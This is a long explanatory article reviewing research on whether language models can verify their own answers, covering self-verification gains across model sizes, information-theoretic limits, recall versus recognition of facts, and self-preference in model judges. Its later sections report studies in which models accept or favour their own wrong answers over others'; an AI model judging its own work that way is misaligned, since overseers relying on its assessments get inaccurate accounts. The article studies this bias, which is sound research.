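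The method of judging mattered at least as much as size. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.4 points but lowered the 14-billion model's by 5.6. Tournaments were also erratic, raising the 72-billion model's accuracy by 6.4 points and lowering the 32-billion model's by one point. Written verdicts slightly improved accuracy on most individual questions, while filtering by probability often pushed accuracy on a question towards 0% or 100%.

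The methods also caught different errors. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the probability, the written verdict and the written mark each gained 2.1 to 2.5 points when used alone, but keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.7 points. A result from a single prompt can therefore understate how many of its own errors a model can detect.

It is doubtful that the trend carries over to the models people use, which are further trained as assistants. When Song and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with such models, the relative gap did not rise steadily with size in the Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 families. It did in the Llama-2 family, but that result is based on only three models.

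### A better checker faces harder errors

When a model checks its own work, switching models changes both the solver and the verifier. Song and colleagues varied the two separately by having models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families check one another's work. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the solver.

A stronger solver leaves less room for improvement, so part of the second result would occur even if its errors were no harder to detect. *Hard2Verify* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the share of errors caught, which does not depend on how many errors there are. In it, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. All three caught a larger share of the errors in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them at this task, than in solutions by the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught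 the smallest share in its own solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and better on its own, so a model's own errors are not always the hardest for it to detect.

These opposing effects may explain why the absolute gap stays flat. The larger model is better at checking answers, but the answers it checks also come from a better solver, and the two improvements roughly cancel out.

### Trivia and Sudoku

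The balance also depends on the task. Song and colleagues expected no gain from filtering on trivia, because a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and checking would draw on the same memory. They tested 21 models on 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. The most accurate model answered about 46% correctly, which left plenty of room for improvement, but no model gained more than 0.8 points and several lost accuracy.

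The experiment used only the probability of "Correct", the signal that had given erratic results on mathematics. A recent result suggests that a better signal would not have done much more. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) chose among 32 answers with a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal states. For a Qwen model on the question set TriviaQA, the probe's choice was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for majority voting. On three other sets, the probe was slightly ahead of majority voting once and slightly behind twice. At least one of the 32 attempts was right for 87.9% of the TriviaQA questions, 10.1 points above the probe's accuracy. With 2 attempts, that gap was only 2.4 points; it grew because the model produced more right answers but the probe mostly failed to pick them out.

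These results are consistent with the 2022 finding that answers with a high P(True) are right more often than answers in general. A model may be more confident on subjects it knows well but still be unable to tell which of its answers to a single question is right.

Davidson and colleagues offer more support for factual checking. They asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games played around 2013. It produced the right score about half the time, but when the researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. As with the invented facts, models learn to recognize a fact before they can recall it. They can do neither for facts they have rarely seen and both for very familiar ones, so selection could only help with the facts in between, and an average over thousands of trivia questions might hide that gain. But Davidson and colleagues did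 not test selection among a model's own answers, and they too supplied the false statements themselves.

No model below 70 billion parameters gained as much as one point on the four-by-four sudoku puzzles that Song and colleagues used, even though sudoku answers should, by contrast, be easy to check. A checker only has to confirm that the given digits are still in place and that each of the 12 rows, columns and quadrants contains the digits 1 to 4. Qwen-2 72B improved from 8.8% to 25.8%, Llama-3.1 70B from 1.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen-1.5 72B from 2.0% to 3.3%.

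Size alone was not enough, however, since Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B both did worse after filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many checked mathematics solutions in training but few checked Sudokus, so only the most capable models can work out how to apply the rules. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Whatever the reason, a particular model can be unable to carry out a check that is easy in principle.

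### Reasoning models gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues studied the same question in 37 newer models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine benchmarks, including logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, competition mathematics and tests of scientific and general knowledge. Their main analysis of self-verification covers the 21 models that had undergone post-training, the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

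Verifier gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that solved problems more accurately did not gain more from self-verification. The gain was close to zero for the strongest families, Qwen3 and a set of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One reason is that more accurate solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

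Comparing Qwen models before and after post-training gives a similar result. Post-training raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4 points on average, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification. They became much more useful for checking answers from other model families.

This result conflicts less with Song and colleagues' findings than it appears to, although Lu and colleagues discuss it as a contradiction. Song and colleagues found a rising trend in the relative gap, but verifier gain is an absolute measure, and in absolute terms they found no rise either. Some of the decline in the newer models is also expected from their higher accuracy alone. In the example above, the same checker gained 11.5 points on the answers of a solver with 50% accuracy and 1.8 points on those of a solver with 95% accuracy.

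The advantage of checking other families may have a similar cause. When a strong model checks models from other families instead of itself, many of the solvers are weaker than it is, so there is more room for improvement and the errors are easier to find. A fair comparison would match the solvers for accuracy. Lu and colleagues did find that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, but models that write similar solutions may also be similarly capable.

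Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the newer models already check their work while solving. A reasoning model writes out a long train of thought before it answers, and if it corrects its mistakes along the way, few are left for a separate check to catch. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

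The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, or check a result without using any phrase on the list. More importantly, the comparison covers only four model families, and the two that use these phrases also solve problems most accurately. Higher accuracy, errors that are harder to detect or a bias towards familiar reasoning could each produce the same pattern. A better test would suppress the checking in one model's reasoning and measure whether the gain from a separate check returns.

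The experiment's length limit could also have affected the result. Lu and colleagues stopped each output at 8,192 tokens and discarded solutions without a final answer in the required format. Reasoning models tend to write most on the problems they find hardest, so this may have removed some cases where a second look would have helped.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

The way models are asked to judge may be part of the problem. Song and colleagues found that ten out of ten was the most common mark in every model whose marks they examined. When most attempts receive the top mark, the marks can't be used to choose between them.

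In *V_1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models compare their own solutions two at a time. The model gives each solution a mark from 1 to 10, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. Each solution is first compared with at least two others. The remaining comparisons pair solutions with similar records, as in a chess tournament, because those are the hardest to rank.

Comparing solutions with each other worked better than marking each one separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight attempted fixes for each of 300 software issues, then chose among them using only the issue description and the proposed changes, without running any code. Taking the first attempt solved 26.3% of the issues, taking the attempt with the highest separate mark solved 28.3%, and taking the winner of the comparisons solved 33.3%. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 66.1% of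 a set of programming contest problems when its solutions were marked separately and 73.3% when they were compared.

In one of the paper's examples, only one of 16 solutions to a programming problem was correct. Marked separately, it received an 8 while a wrong solution received a 10, but it won its direct comparisons and came first overall. Majority voting would not have helped, because the other 15 solutions were wrong.

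Singh and colleagues also provide evidence that reasoning models can still benefit from a separate check. On the hardest problems in one programming benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 40.2% with a single attempt to 63.9% when it compared its attempts to choose the best. Lu and colleagues' results therefore seem to apply more to single verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" than to self-evaluation in general. Singh and colleagues tested only a few models, from different families, so their results don't show whether the benefit grows with scale.

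Comparisons have another advantage, which is that a weak preference can be enough. If a model prefers the better of two answers with probability 1/2 + σ, and its votes are independent, the probability that a majority of *r* votes picks the worse answer is at most

exp(−2rσ²)

A model that is right in 60% of comparisons has a σ of 0.1, and with 201 votes the bound is below 2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues argue from this result that repetition can make an imperfect selector reliable. This works only if the model is right in more than half of comparisons. If it picks the wrong answer in 60% of them, the majority of 201 votes will almost always be wrong.

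### The "self-verification cliff"

Jain makes a stronger claim about capability in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, arguing that as models improve, their ability to produce right answers grows faster than their ability to pick them out. The test used 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, so grading is exact. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47 of the problems (54.7%) in at least one of eight attempts, but when it chose among its attempts, it picked a right answer for only 36 (41.9%).

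Selection did help, however. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt. If *s* is the accuracy of a single attempt, then

(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36

which gives an *s* of about 35%. By choosing among its own attempts, the model therefore gained about seven points, or six problems. This is well short of the ceiling, but the ceiling assumes a checker that never makes a mistake.

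Jain also claims that the cliff, the distance between the ceiling and the model's own choice, widens with capability. The test included only one other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, which recovered 43% of its possible improvement. The stronger of the two had the larger distance in points, but with only two models that would happen half the time by chance. They also come from different companies, so training methods, rather than capability, could explain any difference between them. Their recovery rates are close too. GPT-5.4-mini could have gained about 17 problems, and recovering 43% of them instead of 36% would have added about one.

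The same caution applies to Jain's results with a second model as the checker. A stronger verifier from the other family improved selection by 3.5 percentage points (three of 86 problems), and a weaker one reduced it by 2.3 (two problems).

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a much broader sample of 54 combinations of model and benchmark. It found a correlation of only −0.13 between a model's accuracy on a single attempt and its gain from keeping its most confident attempts, too weak to distinguish from zero. However, the study measured that gain in reasoning quality, and a better-reasoned attempt does not always have the right answer.

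## Whether checking can reveal what the model does not know

Filtering their own answers made many models more accurate in mathematics but hardly helped on trivia, as one would expect if checking cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, has a similar implication, and it seems at first to rule out self-improvement altogether.

### The data processing inequality

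The theorem concerns mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a bridge could equally well have opened in any of 16 years, the uncertainty about the date is 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. A record that narrows the date down to two years leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 3 bits about the date. In general,

I(W; M) = H(W) − H(W | M)

Here H(W) is the uncertainty about W, and H(W | M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows M.

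Let W be a fact about the world, M a trained model, and V anything computed from the model's outputs, such as a verdict, a critique or a vote among 1,000 answers. As Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, the inequality applies when the three form a chain, W → M → V, in which V depends on W only through M. Then

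I(W; V) ≤ I(W; M)

Once someone knows M, learning V tells them nothing more about W, so M and V together carry exactly as much information about W as M alone. V by itself cannot carry more than the two together, so it cannot carry more than M.

Adding randomness does not help. A model that has no information about a lottery draw may produce the winning numbers if it guesses often enough, but no calculation it can do will identify the correct guess. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves a version of the theorem for individual objects, in which random processing can increase information only with negligible probability.

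The inequality holds only if V has no other connection to W. A web search, a measurement, a human label or new training data creates such a connection. A calculator does not, because its output depends only on its input, but it may still help by computing more reliably than the model. The connection doesn't have to involve people. Zenil and colleagues point out that an automated scientist could run experiments without human help and still have its errors corrected by the results.

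The prompt is a less obvious source of outside information. A multiple-choice list narrows the answer to a few options, and if people propose true dates more often than false ones, the fact that someone proposed a date is evidence that it is right. A model gets neither kind of help when it checks answers it wrote itself.

The inequality also applies to one fixed model at a time. A larger model trained on more text is a different M, and I(W; M) may be higher for it, so scale can raise the limit even though checking cannot.

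### Information that is hard to reach

The ceiling matters less when a model already has the information it needs but has not worked out what follows from it. Take the number 8,051. Someone looking for its factors by trying the prime numbers in order has to rule out 22 of them before reaching 83. Checking the result takes a single multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check adds no information about the world, because the number already determines its factors:

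H(factors | 8,051) = 0

When the answer to a question follows from the question itself, finding it takes computation, but there is no uncertainty to reduce. The inequality therefore doesn't prevent a model from finding all its errors in arithmetic or logic, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will find them.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. With unlimited computing power, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text. Anyone with less needs the decrypted version. Xu and colleagues define the information that a limited set of predictors, 𝒱, can use:

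I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y | X)

H𝒱 is the lowest average prediction error (measured by the negative log-probability of the outcome) that any predictor in the set can achieve. If the set contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. For a realistic set, decryption can raise the usable information from almost none to a large amount.

According to *Data Checklist* (2024), processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Xu and colleagues call this increase in usable information a violation of the data processing inequality, but ordinary mutual information does not increase.

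The concept of usable information also gives a reason to expect scale to help. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a set of predictors never makes its best predictor worse. If a large model can carry out every computation that a small one can, and more, it could extract more from the same knowledge, provided that training leads it to the additional computations.

Suppose a model has learned from a mistaken web page that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1913. No calculation with "1931" alone will expose the error. To check the date, the model has to rely on what it has learned about the bridge, which includes the error. It could notice a conflict if it had also learned that the designer attended the opening and died in 1920. But if it has learned nothing else that bears on the date, more checking cannot help.

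### The sharpening theory

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, raise the data processing inequality as an objection to self-improvement and answer it with a theory they call sharpening. In this theory the model acts as its own verifier. It scores complete answers, and a selection or training procedure then shifts probability towards the answers it scores highest. The score can be any measure computed from the model alone, but most of the theorems use the simplest one, the log-probability of the answer *y* to the question *x*:

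score(y) = log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes *y* when asked *x*. The answer with the highest score is *y\**.

A model may not give the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it splits its probability equally among ten continuations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 6%. After B, it gives one continuation 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the likeliest next token leads to a 6% answer and misses the 36% one. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model and question.

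The simplest remedy is to draw many answers and keep the most probable, but this works only if *y\** is among them. An answer with probability *p* takes 1/*p* draws on average to appear, or about three for the 36% answer. Huang and colleagues average this number over all questions to get the coverage coefficient:

C = average of 1 / π(y\* | x)

A few questions can dominate the average. If the favourite answer has a probability of 50% on 99 questions and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000. Such low probabilities are realistic for long answers, which a model can word in countless ways.

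Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that only draws answers and reads their probabilities, the number of samples needed for sharpening grows at least in proportion to C in the worst case. Methods that deliberately explore answers the model rarely gives can sometimes avoid this limit, but the paper's worked example uses a highly simplified kind of model.

Under the coverage condition, ordinary selection cannot find an answer that the model practically never produces, even if the model would rate it first. The answer the model rates highest, *y\**, may also be wrong. One form of sharpening raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With a power of four, a model that gives three dates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would give them 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 94% if the first date is right, but fall from 30% to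 6% if the second is. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise found that training on a model's own confidence amplifies its initial preferences and helps only where these are correct.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a model's most probable answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues had several models answer questions in mathematics, logic and science up to 50 times each. Keeping the most probable answer was always better than picking one at random. Compared with choosing the most likely token at each step, it helped every model on at least one task but not on all. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse. On school mathematics, for example, GPT-3.5's most probable answers were often short ones that skipped the reasoning.

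At least one of the 50 answers was almost always right, which Huang and colleagues see as a sign of good coverage. But some of the tasks had only a few possible answers, and on those tasks 50 random guesses would nearly always have included the right one.

### Facts that a model has but cannot produce

Open questions about facts are a harder test of coverage. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a vehicle, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. The researchers then added the right answer and ranked all the candidates with a probe of the model's internal states. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although it was not among the 1,000 answers the model had produced.

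Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the model's own answers was correct for 23.7% of the questions, compared with 21.2% for taking the most likely token at each step. When the correct answer was always included among the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Selecting from the models' own answers therefore missed much of what the models had learned, because they never generated those answers.

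The probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, which gave it outside information about how to interpret the model's states but not about the facts it was tested on. P(True), which needs no labels, ranked answers less well than the probe but always better than the model's probability of generating them. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had a 76% chance of answering "BMW" and almost no chance of answering "Volvo Buses". Its P(True) was 98% for "Volvo Buses", but also 98% for "BMW Group".

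Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, investigated how much scale helps models store facts and how much it helps them recall those facts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that leads up to it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

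Leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, storage failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common. Scale mainly helped these models store more knowledge and did less to help them recall it.

Reasoning before answering helped models recall more of what they had stored. It let models designed to reason recover 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. This is consistent with extra computation helping a model find stored information but not replace what is missing.

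### Where recognising a fact is easier than recalling it

In their study of invented facts, Davidson and colleagues controlled what the models had learned. They wrote ten training sentences for each of 150 facts and kept the test questions out of the training data. They also asked whether an invented medicine cured a real disease such as malaria, to check that the models had not just learned to say yes whenever the medicine's name appeared.

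The models had learned recognition before recall, and they also retained it longer. When training continued with about 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, recall collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and then stabilised, at a higher level in the larger models. Some of the information was evidently still in the models after they could no longer produce it.

Recognition was less useful when a fact changed. The researchers replaced the answer in all the training sentences for a fact and continued training. The models switched to the new answer but also confirmed the old one when asked about it. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It suggests that recognition partly reflects having seen a statement before. If so, a false statement learned in training could pass the check as easily as a true one.

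Leading models show traces of the same problem. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the American charts in a given week, they were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

Davidson and colleagues could not control what the leading models had learned, so they compared events that the media cover to different degrees: stock market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. As with the invented facts, the models needed less coverage to recognize a fact than to recall it. The table shows averages over the three subjects, with the largest model of each family first.

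| Model | Right answer produced | True statement accepted | False statement rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

In both families, the larger models were better at rejecting false statements. The smaller models were trained partly to imitate larger ones, so the models differ in training as well as size.

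More reasoning did not have the same benefit. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed recall and made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to accept both true and false statements. It accepted 91% of the true ones, up from 71%, and rejected 43% of the false ones, down from 54%. Calderon and colleagues found a larger effect, perhaps because they compared reasoning with no reasoning. Reasoning may also help more with recalling the name of a band than a basketball score, which has few associations to work from.

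These results are an optimistic upper limit for self-evaluation, because the researchers supplied the true statements too. A model that confirms the right score when someone proposes it might never have proposed that score itself. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gain on trivia because the models already knew those facts well enough to both recall and recognise them. But even the most accurate model got more than half of the questions wrong, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The results fit better with the models failing to produce the right answers, or failing to pick them out when checking.

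### Which errors the argument limits

The inequality limits what checking can do about missing and false knowledge. If a model has learned nothing about a date, it cannot work the date out by examining its own guesses, but it may be able to tell that it is guessing. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer most often on lottery numbers, less often on basketball and least often on the stock market, which closely matched how well it knew each subject. Gemini 3 Flash never declined. False knowledge is harder to deal with, because the model may be as confident of a date it learned wrongly as of one it learned correctly. Larger models can make fewer errors of both kinds by learning more facts and learning them more accurately, but not by checking harder.

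The argument sets no such limit for slips, such as a dropped minus sign, or for failures of search, such as a proof or a name that the model could have found but did not. Better checking could catch these errors, and checking may improve with scale. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger models relying on their own feedback come closer to the results of training with correct labels. But improvement is not guaranteed, because a model that has learned a faulty method of long division may use the same method to check its result, even though the right answer follows from the question.

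How many errors come from missing knowledge depends on the subject. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on the Wikipedia facts concerned facts it had stored but could not recall, and the share was even higher for stronger models. On old lottery numbers, where models mostly fail even to recognise the right answer, missing knowledge probably accounts for most of the errors.

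## How often models accept their own wrong answers

Better checking could catch slips and failures of search, but researchers have doubted since 2023 that models catch many of them unaided. That year, for *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own reasoning without outside feedback, and the models often ended up with fewer right answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models scoring news summaries gave higher marks to their own, which researchers call self-preference.

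A model may accept its own wrong answer because it is biased towards its own work, or because it can't answer the question and might accept wrong answers from other sources just as often. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models accept a larger share of their own errors, which fits either explanation. To separate the two, an experiment must vary who wrote the wrong answer and nothing else.

### The same mistake in two places

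In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered with a new reply. In one example, the planted text gave the answer to 1 + 1 as 3. The model stopped without correcting the mistake when it was in its own reply, but corrected it when it came from the user.

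The main test covered 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length before answering. Tsui used 286 trivial tasks with obvious mistakes, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions with genuine errors by language models. The measure compares how often a model still reached the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in its own reply / accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

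The average blind spot was 64.5%. A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its success rate at correcting mistakes falls when they are in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the mistakes in a user's message but only 28.4% of the same mistakes in its own reply would have a blind spot of 1 − 28.4/80 = 64.5%. This differs from the share of mistakes in its own reply that it leaves uncorrected, which would be 71.6%.

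The blind spot appeared in both large and small models, and averaged 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems. It also appeared in two commercial models that could be tested this way, at rates of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the question and the mistake are the same in both versions, so a model that corrects the mistake in one has the knowledge to correct it in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the blind spot, which also suggests that the models had the ability but didn't use it. Tsui attributes the failure to training data, because the example answers that developers use to train ordinary assistants rarely contain corrections, and further training on corrections makes the failure less common.

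The 64.5% mainly describes how rarely a model changes course in the middle of an answer. The experiment does not show that models recognise and protect their own work, because they had not written the planted mistakes and nobody had asked them to check anything. Tsui also could not separate the effect of the label on the text from the effect of its position in the conversation. In most studies of self-evaluation, researchers put the finished answer into a new prompt and ask for a verdict, which is closer to the version with the mistake in the user's message.

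Tsui's results for natural errors are more relevant to self-evaluation and less encouraging. When Tsui took mathematical and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting an error as the user's helps a great deal when the model would not have made that mistake, but much less when the mistake is its own. The models may have missed the remaining errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge or because they failed to use it, and this test does not distinguish between the two.

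### Stronger models prefer their own errors more often

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied how self-preference changes with capability. They used tasks with checkable answers to tell bias from a correct judgment that the model's own answer was better. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH500), the academic test MMLU and short Python programs (MBPP+).

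Chen and colleagues used eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. It wasn't told which model had written which answer, and it could declare a tie. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, every comparison was run twice, with the order reversed the second time.

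Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging answers to it. On pairs of answers where exactly one was right, the correlation between a model's accuracy at the task and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 in programming. Stronger models also preferred their own answers more often, but the answers they preferred were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem in such a pair, that answer was right 97% of the time.

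When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against a correct one, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models generally made this mistake more often than weaker ones, though the trend was less clear in programming.

These figures are compatible because a strong model's own answer is seldom wrong. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs, each containing its own answer and another, with only one of the two right. Its own answer is right in 960 pairs, and it prefers that answer in 950 of them. It also prefers its own answer in 34 of the 40 pairs where that answer is wrong. It is therefore correct in 950 of the 984 cases where it prefers its own answer, or 97%, yet it misjudges 85% of the pairs where its own answer is wrong.

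Chen and colleagues interpret the trend as overconfidence that grows with capability. But the 40 pairs in the example come from questions that a strong solver got wrong, and a judge may choose badly on questions that are too hard for it, no matter who wrote the answers.

### Equally wrong answers by other models

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the comparison that was missing. They took the questions a judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with a wrong answer by another model. The judge then chose between this substitute and the same better answer as before. Whatever self-preference there is should appear as an excess:

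excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

For open-ended tasks such as translation, "wrong" here means that other language models judged the answer worse than the alternative. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The rest appeared equally when neither answer was the judge's own.

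Models' apparent bias toward their own work reversed most strikingly on the news summaries that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had studied. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they picked other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

The average of 10.4% is a poor guide to any particular model, because judges with a negative excess offset those with a large positive one. On MMLU, the excess rises with model size. The column for other models' answers is the difference between the two columns next to it.

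| Judge | Questions | Picks own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 111 | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 145 | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
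| Llama 3.1 70B | 109 | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

About 5% of the apparent self-preference remains for the smallest Qwen model, and 31% for the largest. The middle column shows that the Qwen judges did only slightly better with other models' answers than guessing, which would pick the wrong answer half the time. They showed no steady improvement between 3 and 72 billion parameters. On questions they couldn't answer, the larger judges were therefore not much better than the smaller ones at spotting other models' errors, and they were worse at spotting their own.

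Larger models show an excess on some tasks but not others. In mathematics, seven of the 11 judges had none, including all four Llama models. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points, but on only 20 questions, because it made few errors that another model had avoided. Larger models did show an excess on open-ended tasks. On a test of instruction-following, it rose from about zero for the Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters to 11.9 points at 32 billion, with at least 870 questions for each model. Meanwhile, the uncorrected figure fell from 50% to 22%, so without the control the largest of these models would have looked the least biased.

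The control doesn't ensure that the two wrong answers are equally convincing, which could affect this trend in particular. A strong judge's wrong answer may contain one subtle slip while a weaker model's substitute is plainly confused, giving the judge a good reason to find its own more persuasive. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only substitutes from models of similar accuracy. The results were consistent with the main analysis but less precise, so some of the rise with size may still reflect more convincing errors.

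Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate study. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

### What the remaining preference might be

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In their tests, GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at telling its own summaries from others. If recognition caused the preference, the preference would probably grow as models got better at recognising their own text.

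*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that the evidence for that link is only a correlation. A model may write in a certain style because it regards that style as good, and it would then prefer any text in that style, including text by others. GPT-4 was the best at identifying its own summaries, but in the controlled comparison it did not favour them over equally weak ones, which also counts against recognition as a general cause.

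In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own model family.

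It is also unclear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they first wrote out a long train of thought. Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary assistant models to reason step by step and found inconsistent effects on the excess; the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues also tested some models trained for long reasoning.

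### Own errors in medical images

Jin and colleagues' study of medical images seems to contradict the finding that little self-preference remains after a control. Six models answered questions from five datasets, then judged their own answers in a new prompt. They accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the share of wrong answers they accepted was larger than the share of right answers they rejected.

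To find out whether the models were lenient towards wrong answers in general or only towards their own, Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers of all six. The prompt was the same each time and did not identify which model had written the answer. They then used a statistical model to adjust for differences in how often each verifier accepts answers and how often verifiers in general accept each model's errors. After these adjustments, all six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

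The effect is large, but no model accepted its own errors 8.5 times as often as other models' errors, because 8.5 is a ratio of odds, not frequencies. For example, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 gives about 3.5, which means the verifier accepts 78% of its own errors. Multiplying them by 8.5 gives about 12.8, or 93%.

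Some of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of unit, which makes an average of 10.4% and a ratio of 8.5 seem further apart than they are. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time and another model's 42.1% of the time. That is an odds ratio of about 2.6, which is within the range for the medical models.

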